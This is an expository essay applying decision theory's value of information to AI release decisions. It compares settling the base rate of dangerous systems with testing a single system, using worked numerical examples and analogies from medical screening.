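# Value of information about AI danger: settling the base rate or testing the system

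## The release decision and what information can be worth

In decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to fare by learning something before choosing than by choosing straight away. AI developers and regulators now regularly face a choice of this kind when they decide whether to release a system that might be dangerous or find out more first. The big AI laboratories all publish safety evaluations before they deploy a new model, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Other people study how often systems of a given kind turn out to be dangerous.

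Settling how often AI systems are dangerous and testing a particular system draw on the same money and the same few experts. Which is the better use of them depends on what the knowledge is for, so most of what follows concerns the release decision.

### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

The base rate is the share of comparable AI systems that are too dangerous to release. Someone who knows only what kind of system a new one is can use the base rate as their prior, the probability they assign to the system being dangerous before seeing its test results. An evaluation is a test or investigation of that one system whose result is evidence about whether it is dangerous.

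Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds of danger after the result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

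Suppose that 20 of every 100 comparable systems are dangerous, and that an evaluation has a miss rate (the share of dangerous systems it passes) and a false-alarm rate (the share of safe systems it flags) of 20% each. A dangerous system passes 20% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. It lowers the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. Of the 68 systems that pass, 4 are dangerous, which is the same 6%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

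Real tests can be much weaker than that. Kaur considers a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and asks how well that result distinguishes a harm rate of one in 1,000 prompts from one in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower a 20% prior on the higher rate only to about 16%. With a fixed number of prompts, finding no harm is stronger evidence when the harm is more common. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate.

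Learning that the prior odds of danger should have been half as high has the same effect on the posterior odds as a test result with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The two pieces of information may still differ greatly in value, because their value depends on the decision that follows.

### When releasing beats withholding

In the simplest version there are two options, release and withhold, and two ways to go wrong. Releasing a dangerous system costs L. Withholding a safe one costs C, in lost revenue, lost benefit to users, or whatever else the delay destroys. Releasing a safe system and withholding a dangerous one cost nothing. If p is the probability of danger, the expected loss (each possible loss weighted by its probability) is

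- pL for releasing, and
- (1 − p)C for withholding.

Releasing is better as long as pL < (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p < C/(C + L). Above this fraction, the danger threshold, withholding has the lower expected loss. Equivalently, the odds of danger must stay below C/L. Kaur uses the odds form, under which a laboratory should deploy only if the posterior odds of danger are at most C/L, and illustrates it with an unsafe release that causes 100 times the loss of a delay.

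Suppose, as a running example, that withholding a safe system causes a loss of C = 1 and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of L = 99. The danger threshold is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Two camps dispute the base rate, with one putting it at 0.2% and the other at 5%. The person deciding finds them equally credible, so she averages the two and holds a prior of 2.6%. These figures are illustrative and were not estimated from real systems. A reader who thinks a dangerous release is a million times worse than a delay can use that ratio instead, which lowers the threshold.

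| Probability of danger | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (first camp) | 0.198 | 0.998 | release |
| 1% (danger threshold) | 0.990 | 0.990 | either |
| 2.6% (equal weights) | 2.574 | 0.974 | withhold |
| 5% (second camp) | 4.950 | 0.950 | withhold |

The best choice now is to withhold, at an expected loss of 0.974. The camps would choose differently, so their disagreement matters to the decision. But a choice made today, with nothing further to learn, depends only on the average of 2.6%, because the expected losses of releasing and withholding are both linear in p. Someone torn between 0.2% and 5% would make the same choice, and expect the same loss, as someone sure of 2.6%, though the two differ in what they could still find out.

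Real releases involve more than two options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several release conditions for the most advanced models by the expected harm from cyber misuse. On its calibration as of June 2026, expected harm is above the range it proposes as acceptable for both public API access and ordinary access with strong safeguards, and clearly below that range for internal use alone. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirm the safeguards. The paper puts more weight on this structure than on its point estimates, which is fair because so much depends on scenario priors. More options mean more thresholds, so a finding that wouldn't change a choice between two options could still move a system from one tier to the next. The logic of valuing information is the same with two options, and the arithmetic is simpler.

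### The value of information and its ceiling

The value of a piece of information is the expected loss of the best choice now, minus the expected loss if the chooser learns the finding first and then picks the best option. Because nobody knows the finding in advance, the second figure is an average over all possible findings, weighted by probability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of any signal in the same way, as how much it could reduce expected loss if the person receiving it used it optimally.

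The concept took its working form in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer covered the value of sampling in their textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, followed in 1966 with a short paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, even though the loss matters more to a decision maker.

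Howard imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal any unknown quantity for a fee. The most anyone should pay is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's answer minus the expected profit without it. No experiment on the same question can be worth more than that, because no real study can do better than a perfect answer.

He worked this out for a company bidding on a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that, and learning the lowest rival bid instead would add 27/96. The second uncertainty is only twice as wide as the first, yet resolving it is worth 27 times as much, because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own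 cost gives it much less to act on. Likewise, in disputes over AI danger, the distance between two estimates is a poor guide to the value of reconciling them.

For the release decision, the clairvoyant would tell the chooser whether the system is dangerous. The chooser would then release a safe system or withhold a dangerous one, and would lose nothing either way. The expected loss would fall from 0.974 to zero, so 0.974 is the most that any information about this system could be worth. If withholding a safe system costs a developer 10 million dollars, no forecast, audit or test is worth more than 9.74 million dollars for this one release.

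All of that 0.974 comes from safe systems. Someone who would withhold anyway already avoids every dangerous release, so perfect information helps only by letting them release the safe systems. The first camp would release, so its ceiling of 0.198 comes entirely from catching dangerous systems in time. The ceiling is highest, at 0.99, for someone whose probability of danger is exactly at the 1% threshold.

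### Why free information cannot have a negative value, and when it is worth nothing

A free test cannot leave a single person who minimises expected loss worse off on average, even if it sometimes misleads. The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through it line by line. Applied to the release decision, the proof runs as follows.

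Let the possible findings be numbered k, let finding k turn up with probability q_k, and let p_k be the probability of danger after it. The p_k, weighted by the q_k, average out to the prior p. Now imagine a chooser who learns the finding and ignores it, sticking with whatever looked best beforehand. Because the loss of a fixed choice is a straight-line function of the probability, that stubborn chooser's average loss is exactly today's loss. A chooser who pays attention picks the smaller of the two losses at each p_k, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than the one the stubborn chooser is stuck with. Averaging over the findings gives

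Σ q_k · min(p_k L, (1 − p_k)C) ≤ min(pL, (1 − p)C)

The left side is the expected loss after learning and the right side is the expected loss now, so their difference, the value of information, is zero or more. It is zero exactly when the same option is best after every possible finding. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Others had reached the answer before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

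A test is worth nothing to the release decision when no result could change that decision, and this happens more often than one would think. At a prior of 2.6%, the odds of danger are about 1 to 37.5, and releasing becomes the better choice only when they drop below 1 to 99. That requires a result with a likelihood ratio under 0.378. Suppose that in Kaur's benchmark a dangerous system produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 and the probability of danger falls to about 2.0%, still twice the 1% threshold. Any harmful output raises the probability. The chooser withholds the system whatever the result, so the benchmark is worth nothing to this decision, even though it carries some information in Shannon's sense. By Kaur's formula, the choice could change only after about 1,940 prompts with no harmful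 output.

The theorem concerns averages, and a single finding can still do harm. In a 1967 sequel, also in Howard and Matheson, Howard returned to the bidding company and found that learning its own cost has a 19 in 32 chance of making no difference to its profit and a 7 in 32 chance of reducing it. In the release decision, even a test well worth running can do harm if a dangerous system passes it. The chooser would have withheld the system without the test, but now releases it and loses 99 units instead of none.

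Good's proof also depends on assumptions, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information has to be free, which is never true of AI evaluations, so their cost has to be subtracted afterwards. Finding out must not change the facts. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he has already lit it, which used it up. The decision-maker also has to be confident of updating correctly and then acting on the result, because evidence is no help to someone who reads it properly and then picks the worst option.

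AI evaluation looks weakest on the last assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities have practical value only if the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override accurate results. If a laboratory is going to release on schedule whatever its red team reports, the red team's work has zero value to that release, however good the tests are.

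Some departures from the set-up break the theorem altogether. Skyrms notes that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates, so a chooser may refuse free information for fear of what the resulting act would indicate. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people who hold ranges of probability instead of single numbers. It can also fail when more than one party is choosing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI lowers the defender's expected utility. In one game, the AI learns the defender's type and can announce it before the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to saying nothing, but once the AI knows, it has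 an incentive to disclose, and the attacker can work that out. A regulator ruling on one system is reasonably close to the lone chooser of Good's proof, but a developer watching its rivals may not be.

### Three things that effort can buy

Effort can go into settling the base rate, by finding out whether the first camp or the second is right. Decision analysts call the value of settling one unknown completely, while the others stay open, the value of partial perfect information. Settling the base rate still leaves open whether this particular system is dangerous. Effort can also go into testing the system itself. The value of a test result depends on the test's miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the prior that the result has to shift.

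Money can also go toward learning how good the test is, and Kaur shows why this is a separate expense. Suppose a red-teaming procedure, a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models. If it succeeds against only 10% of safe ones, a single failure to provoke harmful behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If it also succeeds against 90% of safe models, the same failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. Red-teaming reports tend to lead with the success rate against dangerous models, which is identical in the two cases. Telling the cases apart requires running the procedure on models already known to be safe, which also takes money and expert time.

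## What it is worth to settle the base rate

If the two camps settled their dispute over the base rate, the chooser would learn only that her prior should be 0.2% or 5%, where now it is 2.6%. That can be enough to change her choice, and four steps give its value:

1. List the rival base rates and give each a weight, which is the probability that it is the correct one.
2. For each rate, find the better choice and its expected loss.
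3. Average those losses, using the weights.
4. Subtract the average from the expected loss of the best choice now.

In the running example, each camp has a weight of 1/2. If the low camp is right and the base rate is 0.2%, the chooser should release, at an expected loss of 0.198. If the high camp is right and it is 5%, she should withhold, at an expected loss of 0.950. The average of these losses is 0.574. If the dispute isn't settled, her best choice has an expected loss of 0.974, so settling it is worth 0.400. For a developer who loses 10 million dollars by withholding a safe system, that is 4 million dollars for one release, and more if the same answer guides later releases.

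Settling the base rate helps only if the low camp is right. The chooser withholds today and would still withhold if the high camp were right. If the low camp were right, she would release, and her expected loss would fall from 0.998 to 0.198. This reduction of 0.8 has a probability of 1/2, so settling the base rate is worth 0.400. An expected loss of 0.574 would remain even if she knew the base rate. Most of that, 0.475, comes from the safe systems she would withhold if the rate were 5%, because 95 of every 100 systems would then be safe and she could not tell which.

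### Partial perfect information

Health economists call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. For rival base rates bᵢ with weights wᵢ, and p for their weighted average, it is

min(pL, (1 − p)C) − Σ wᵢ · min(bᵢL, (1 − bᵢ)C)

The first term is the expected loss now, and the sum is the expected loss once the chooser knows the base rate. This is Good's inequality with base rates in place of test findings, so the value cannot be negative. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, give the formula for any number of options and add that the result is an upper limit on the value of data that bear only on that one unknown. The list of rivals can also be long. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, for example, puts a weight on each of 37 models of an Ebola outbreak.

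Tuberculosis screening is an example where the unknown is a prevalence, the medical counterpart of a base rate. Maheswaran and Barton (2012), in *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals*, compared nine ways of screening adults in sub-Saharan Africa who test positive for HIV. People who screen positive get tuberculosis treatment, and the rest get a preventive drug. The cheapest strategy, examining everyone's sputum under a microscope, was also the best choice whether a year of life in full health was valued at 2,167 or 6,500 US dollars.

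They were 96% sure of that choice at the lower price, and perfect information about everything in the model was worth only 2.0 million dollars across the region. At the higher price they were 58% sure, and it was worth 97.7 million. Knowing the prevalence of active and latent tuberculosis would by itself have been worth 51.5 million, compared with 8.9 million for knowing exactly how accurate the screening strategies are. At the lower price the separate values add up to about 4 million, twice the value of knowing everything, so these figures can't be read as shares of a total.

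Whether it is worth more to settle the base rate or the test's accuracy depends partly on how much is already known about each. Maheswaran and Barton found that settling prevalence was worth more, partly because they knew much less about it. Their range for the prevalence of active tuberculosis ran from 3.6% to 24.7%, whereas the many accuracy studies they pooled put the share of cases that microscopy catches between 35% and 45%. The ranking could easily be reversed for AI systems, because their evaluations have no comparable record of accuracy studies.

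### Research that only narrows the dispute

Few studies settle a question completely. Suppose a study points to the right camp 90% of the time, whichever camp is right. If the result favours the low camp, the weight on the high camp falls from 1/2 to 1/10, the prior falls to 0.68%, and the chooser releases. If it favours the high camp, she withholds as before. Health economists call the value of such a study the expected value of sample information, the subject of *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019).

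The project is worth 0.160, less than half the value of a perfect answer, because a mistake adds more to the chooser's expected loss than a correct answer removes. When the project correctly favours the low camp, it reduces her expected loss by 0.8. When it favours the low camp but the true rate is 5%, she releases at an expected loss of 4.950 instead of withholding at 0.950, an increase of 4. The reduction happens 45% of the time and the increase 5% of the time, so the project's value is 0.360 − 0.200 = 0.160.

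Since the loss from a mistake is five times the gain from a correct answer, the chooser will keep withholding unless a finding is at least five times as probable if the low camp is right as if the high camp is. Statisticians call this ratio of probabilities a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 5 lowers the weight on the high camp from 1/2 to 1/6, where the prior is exactly 1% and the two choices are equally good.

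| How often the research points to the right camp | Weight on the high camp if it favours the low camp | Choice after that finding | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | withhold | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | withhold | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | release | 0.160 |
| 95% | 5% | release | 0.280 |
| 100% | 0% | release | 0.400 |

A single study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, even though it lowers the prior from 2.6% to about 2.1% when it favours the low camp. Four such studies with independent errors are together worth less than 0.001, so a funder who judged the programme by its first few studies would conclude that it was useless. With ten, the chooser would release when at least seven favour the low camp, and the ten are worth 0.043. Twenty-five are worth about 0.166, slightly more than the single project that is right 90% of the time. But studies that draw on the same incidents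 or the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, and then twenty-five may do little better than a few.

It may also be impossible to reach the ceiling of 0.400. The journal version of *Value of Information* separates inputs that draw directly on data from inputs that rest on belief. For the first kind, the formula gives the most that further data from the same source could be worth. For the second, it still measures how much of the uncertainty comes from that input, but collecting data that would sharpen the belief may not be feasible. Estimates of the share of AI systems that are dangerous often rest on belief, though some forecasting projects have tried to shift those beliefs.

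### Disputes with no value to the decision

Suppose instead that the camps put the base rate at 2% and 5%. With equal weights the chooser's prior is 3.5%, and she withholds at an expected loss of 0.965. If she learned which camp was right, she would still withhold, at a loss of 0.980 if the rate is 2% and 0.950 if it is 5%. The average is 0.965, the same as her expected loss now, so settling the dispute is worth 0 for this release. Changing the weights or widening the gap to 2% and 50% doesn't change that, because she would withhold whichever camp was right.

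A much smaller disagreement can be worth settling. If two equally weighted camps put the base rate at 0.8% and 1.2%, settling it is worth 0.100, because the 1% threshold lies between their estimates.

Settling the base rate does have value to someone who wants to estimate it. Jackson and colleagues also apply their method to estimation, where the loss is the expected squared error, so any reduction in uncertainty counts as a gain. They used it to estimate how common HIV is among men in London who have sex with men. By that standard, settling whether the base rate is 2% or 5% is useful, and a research funder may want it done, but the money shouldn't come from a budget meant to improve this release decision.

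The threshold depends on the stakes, so which disputes matter does too. If one camp puts the base rate at 0.2% and the other at 5%, the threshold falls between them only if a dangerous release is between 19 and 499 times as bad as withholding a safe system. Someone who thinks it is a million times as bad would withhold under either figure, so settling the dispute, which was worth 0.400 in the running example, is worth nothing to them.

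Published studies also report cases where information is worth nothing. Cromwell, Gaudet and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia*, asked whether women in British Columbia who had been treated or followed for precancerous cervical lesions should also have regular screening for anal cancer. Screening cost about 20,600 dollars for each year of life gained, far below their limit of 50,000. Perfect information about most inputs was worth nothing because it would not have changed the decision to screen. They report two exceptions. Perfect information about the cost of the test was worth 48 cents per woman, and perfect information about the share of true cases it catches was worth 5 cents.

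When they then counted quality-adjusted years of life, screening no longer had a clear advantage, and perfect information about the quality of life of women with undetected high-grade lesions was worth 475 dollars per woman. A finding that more information has no value holds only for the losses included in the calculation. An AI developer who counts lost revenue but leaves out harm to the public could wrongly conclude that learning more about the danger is worth nothing.

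Information can also have no value because the options are too limited. In *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, Eze, Geard and colleagues (2023) considered a town of 450,000 people in the Asia-Pacific islands that had to decide, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, how many intensive care beds to add, up to a maximum of 200. If spare beds did no harm to other patients, the best choice was always to add all 200, so there was no value in learning how bad the outbreak would be. Learning how infectious children were relative to adults had no value for the decision, whatever the cost of a spare bed. They caution that it might matter to other decisions, such as how many general ward beds and health workers to provide.

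### The weights on the camps

The weight on each camp affects both the chooser's prior and the average over answers. With a weight of w on the high camp, settling the dispute is worth 0.8 × (1 − w) if she would now withhold, and 4w if she would now release. The value peaks at 0.667 when w is 1/6, where she is indifferent between withholding and releasing. *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease* shows the same pattern across 72 countries, with the value of information about each input generally peaking at the prices where the best strategy changes.

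The value can therefore be the same for people who hold very different weights. Someone who gives the high camp a weight of 10% would release, and settling the base rate is worth 0.400 to her because it might show that releasing is a mistake. Someone at 50% would withhold, and settling it is also worth 0.400 to her because it might allow her to release. At 98% confidence in the low camp, the value falls to 0.080. Someone certain of either camp sees no value in settling the base rate, but that is a poor reason not to settle it if her certainty is misplaced.

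Eze and colleagues use equal weights to represent having no prior knowledge. This follows the principle of non-sufficient reason, which gives alternatives equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one. Rzepiński (2023), in *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, recounts the standard objection that the principle suits coins and dice and little else. Equal weights also depend on how the camps are divided. Suppose that the low camp is really two schools, one that puts the base rate at 0.1% and another at 0.3%. Equal weights for three schools give the high camp 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the value of settling the dispute rises from 0.400 to 0.533, although nobody has learned anything new about AI systems.

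One alternative is to ask experts. In *Which uncertainty?*, Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011) had an expert panel propose rival explanations for a failure in a managed wildlife population and then assign them prior weights. Another is to try several sets of weights and see how much the answer changes. At one setting of the cost of spare beds, Eze and colleagues found that perfect information was worth 65 beds with equal weights and 33 beds with weights that favoured a mild outbreak. A cheap study would be worth doing at either value.

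### Which systems count as comparable

A base rate depends on which systems are counted, a group that statisticians call the reference class. Dangerous systems are probably rarer among all AI models ever released than among models that can run code and act online without supervision. A new system that can do both belongs to both classes, so the camps may be quoting base rates for different classes. If they are, part of their dispute is over what the new system resembles.

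Epidemiologists have the same problem with new outbreaks. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* compares three models of how foot-and-mouth disease spreads between farms. In one case it gives extra weight to the model of the 2001 epidemic in Britain, on the view that a new British outbreak would follow the same course. In the other it weights all three equally, because a new outbreak might happen in another country or under different movement restrictions.

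Such choices can matter more than the figures inside any one model. *Exploring Structural Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Modeling of Gestational Diabetes Screening* reports that, in its main analysis of screening in Norway, perfect information was worth less than 20 million dollars over ten years. The value rose to more than 100 million dollars when the model included an assumed effect of screening on later diabetes, taken from either of two published sources.

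For the release decision, the simplest check is to vary the weights and the reference class together. Each column in the table below multiplies both camps' rates by the same factor, as a rough stand-in for a safer or more dangerous reference class. Each entry is the value of settling the dispute.

| Weight on the high camp | Half the rates (0.1% and 2.5%) | Stated rates (0.2% and 5%) | Double (0.4% and 10%) | Five times (1% and 25%) |
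|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0 |

A project that settles the dispute at a cost of 0.05 is worthwhile in every cell of the first three columns. At a cost of 0.25, whether it is worthwhile depends on the weights. Settling the dispute is worth nothing in the last column, because even the low camp's figure has reached the danger threshold. It is also worth nothing when the rates are a fifth of those stated, because even the high camp's figure is then below the threshold.

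If the chooser can't decide which column she is in, she can weight the columns as well as the camps. Suppose she weights the camps equally and thinks the stated rates and the fivefold rates are equally likely. Her prior is then 7.8%, and settling the dispute between the camps is worth 0.200, half of what it was worth when she was sure of the reference class.

### The dispute over pre-test probabilities in medicine

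Doctors have argued about priors for decades. A diagnostician who uses Bayes' theorem must estimate how likely the patient is to have the disease before seeing the test result. This estimate is called the pre-test probability, and many diagnosticians distrust the method because it seems subjective. Rzepiński attributes the differences between diagnosticians' estimates to their choice of reference class, their clinical experience, and their skill at noticing signs such as a heart murmur. Novices and experienced physicians often give different estimates even for fairly simple cases.

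The choice of base rate can decide whether a patient is treated. In Rzepiński's example, a disease has a prevalence of 15% among similar patients, and doctors treat it when its probability reaches 90%. A positive first test raises the probability to 35%. A second, stronger test is also positive. A doctor who starts the second calculation from 35% arrives at 92% and treats the patient, while one who starts again from 15% arrives at just under 80% and does not. Rzepiński sides with the first doctor, because the second doctor accepted the first test as informative and then ignored its result.

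It is harder to say where the 15% should come from. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series of cases, held that a single event has no probability. The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a compromise in which the doctor starts from a class with good statistics and adjusts for whatever else is relevant about the patient. Rzepiński points out that this leaves open what justifies an adjustment and how large it may be. A regulator who starts from the record of earlier AI models and adjusts for a new capability has the same problem and a much shorter record.

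Rzepiński answers that much of the subjectivity in medicine is harmless. He imagines two commuters who take the same bus line in opposite directions. John's bus is always on time and Mary's never is, so they give different probabilities of a punctual arrival, but each would accept the other's figure after learning of the other's experience. He borrows Gillies's term "intersubjective" for a probability that a group shares because its members have a common purpose and exchange relevant information. Pooling evidence could likewise bring camps in the AI dispute together where they differ because they have seen different incidents or test results. The value of settling the base rate is a guide to how much that pooling is worth. But much of the dispute concerns harms that have not happened yet, so there are few cases to pool, and some parties may reject any shared weights.

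In another example, John takes a taxi to catch a flight even though he knows the bus is reliable, because missing the flight would be so bad for him. Rzepiński treats this as a more radical kind of subjectivity, in which a person's stakes shape the probability itself. Decision theory offers a simpler description, in which John can agree with everyone else about the bus and still take the taxi because he would lose more by arriving late. Likewise, two regulators who both accept a base rate of 0.2% will disagree about release if one thinks a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a delay and the other thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. The first regulator's danger threshold is 1%, so she releases, while the second's is about 0.1%, so she withholds. More research on the base rate will bring them to the same decision only if it puts the figure below 0.1% or above 1%.

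## What one more evaluation of the system is worth

If the chooser in the running example knew the base rate, her expected loss would still be 0.574, mainly because she couldn't tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Evaluating the system can help her do so, though any real evaluation will sometimes be wrong. The evaluation's value depends on the prior, the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the loss C from withholding a safe system and the loss L from releasing a dangerous one.

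### The value of a test

With a prior p of 2.6%, the chooser withholds if she has no test. If she runs one and follows it, she releases the system when it passes. That saves C if the system is safe and costs L if it is dangerous. Let m be the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The probability that the system is safe and passes is (1 − p)(1 − f), and the probability that it is dangerous and passes is pm, so the test is worth

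(1 − p)(1 − f)C − pmL

In the running example this comes to 0.974 × (1 − f) − 2.574 × m.

Someone whose prior is below the danger threshold would release without a test. For them a test helps by flagging dangerous systems and hurts by flagging safe ones, so its value is

p(1 − m)L − (1 − p)fC

If the formula gives a negative number, the chooser does better keeping her original choice whatever the result, so the test is worth 0.

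Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same two formulas for medical tests, where treating a patient corresponds to withholding a system. They trace the formula for low probabilities to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast. Those places correspond to a chooser who would withhold the system without another evaluation.

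The table gives the value of a test in the running example when its miss rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Probability of danger after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.974 |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.797 |
| 10% | 0.30% | 0.619 |
| 16.2% | 0.51% | 0.400 |
| 20% | 0.66% | 0.264 |
| 25% | 0.88% | 0.087 |
| 27.5% or more | above 1% | 0 |

Each percentage point of error lowers the test's value by about 0.035. A test that is wrong 16.2% of the time is worth as much for this release decision as settling the dispute between the camps. At an error rate of 27.5%, a pass no longer brings the probability of danger below the 1% threshold, so the chooser withholds the system whatever the result.

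At a prior of 2.6%, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point adds about 0.026 to the value of a test that the chooser follows, while lowering the false-alarm rate by one point adds about 0.010. A test that misses 5% of dangerous systems and flags 40% of safe ones is worth 0.456. A test that misses 40% of dangerous systems and flags 5% of safe ones is worth nothing, because passing it is too weak as evidence of safety to justify release.

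Allenbrand (2026) proves in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, that a more accurate test adds no value as long as the same action is best after every result. In the running example, a developer who spends a year cutting a test's error rates from 40% to 30% gains nothing for the release decision, although cutting them by a few more points would be valuable.

### The two thresholds

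A test is worth running only over a certain range of priors. Pauker and Kassirer worked out this range for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only when the probability is between the two, and then use the result to decide whether to treat.

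For the release decision, let c be the cost of running the test, including any harm from the delay. Setting each of the two value formulas equal to c and solving for p gives

- a lower threshold of (fC + c) / (fC + (1 − m)L), below which the chooser should release without testing, and
- an upper threshold of ((1 − f)C − c) / ((1 − f)C + mL), above which she should withhold without testing.

A free test with 10% error rates is worth running only if the prior is between 0.11% and 8.3%. Below that range, even a flagged system is less than 1% likely to be dangerous. Above it, even a system that passes is more than 1% likely to be. If the test costs 0.05, the range narrows to between 0.17% and 7.9%, and at 0.5 it narrows to between 0.67% and 3.7%. At 0.792 it shrinks to a single point, the danger threshold of 1%.

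Odds give a quick way to check whether a free test could change the choice. A test with 10% error rates multiplies the odds of danger by 9 if it flags the system and divides them by 9 if the system passes. The danger threshold is at odds of 1 to 99, so the test can change the choice only if the prior odds are between 1 to 891 and 1 to 11, or probabilities of about 0.11% and 8.3%. A test with 20% error rates changes the odds by a factor of 4, so it can change the choice only if the prior probability is between about 0.25% and 3.9%.

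*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives an example of a patient above the upper threshold. Over 90% of men with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, have coronary artery disease. If the probability is 90%, an abnormal exercise test raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision.

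Most men who might be screened for prostate cancer are at the other end. Böttcher and Felder examined two blood tests and an ultrasound test, alone and in every combination. They assumed, from earlier work, that a biopsy benefits a man with cancer four times as much as it harms a man without it. On that assumption, testing is worthwhile only when the probability of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%. In Germany the ten-year probability of developing prostate cancer is 0.4% for a man of 45 and 6.7% for a man of 75. On these figures, none of the tests is worthwhile for a man unless something other than his age raises the probability.

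The thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors to use non-invasive tests for stable coronary artery disease only if its probability was between 15% and 85%, because the tests were about 85% accurate. Böttcher and Felder point out that this advice leaves out the cost of testing. It also assumes that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating an ill one does good. With equal stakes and a free test, testing is worthwhile when the probability lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. A regulator who used this rule for AI systems would run a test with 10% error rates only if the probability of danger was above 10%. She would release a system with a 2.6% chance of being dangerous without testing it. But if a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a delay, testing that system is worth 0.619 times the harm of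 a delay.

Higher stakes do not always favour more testing, however. With a prior of 2.6%, the 10% test has value only if a dangerous release is between about 4 and 337 times as bad as withholding a safe system. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would withhold the system even after a pass. Allenbrand makes the same point about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where greater harm from a missed case may strengthen the argument for treating at once instead of waiting for a test. Someone who would withhold the system even after a pass could still benefit from a much better test, since a perfect one would be worth 0.974 to them.

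### How the value changes with the prior

Between the thresholds, the value of a free test rises in a straight line until the prior reaches the danger threshold, then falls in a straight line.

| Prior | Value of a perfect test | Value with 10% error rates | Value with 20% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.198 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.346 | 0.197 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.792 | 0.594 |
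| 2.6% | 0.974 | 0.619 | 0.264 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

Below the danger threshold, the test's value grows quickly as dangerous systems become more common, because there are more of them to detect. Above the threshold, its value shrinks as the test misses more of them. A perfect test misses none, so its value barely falls.

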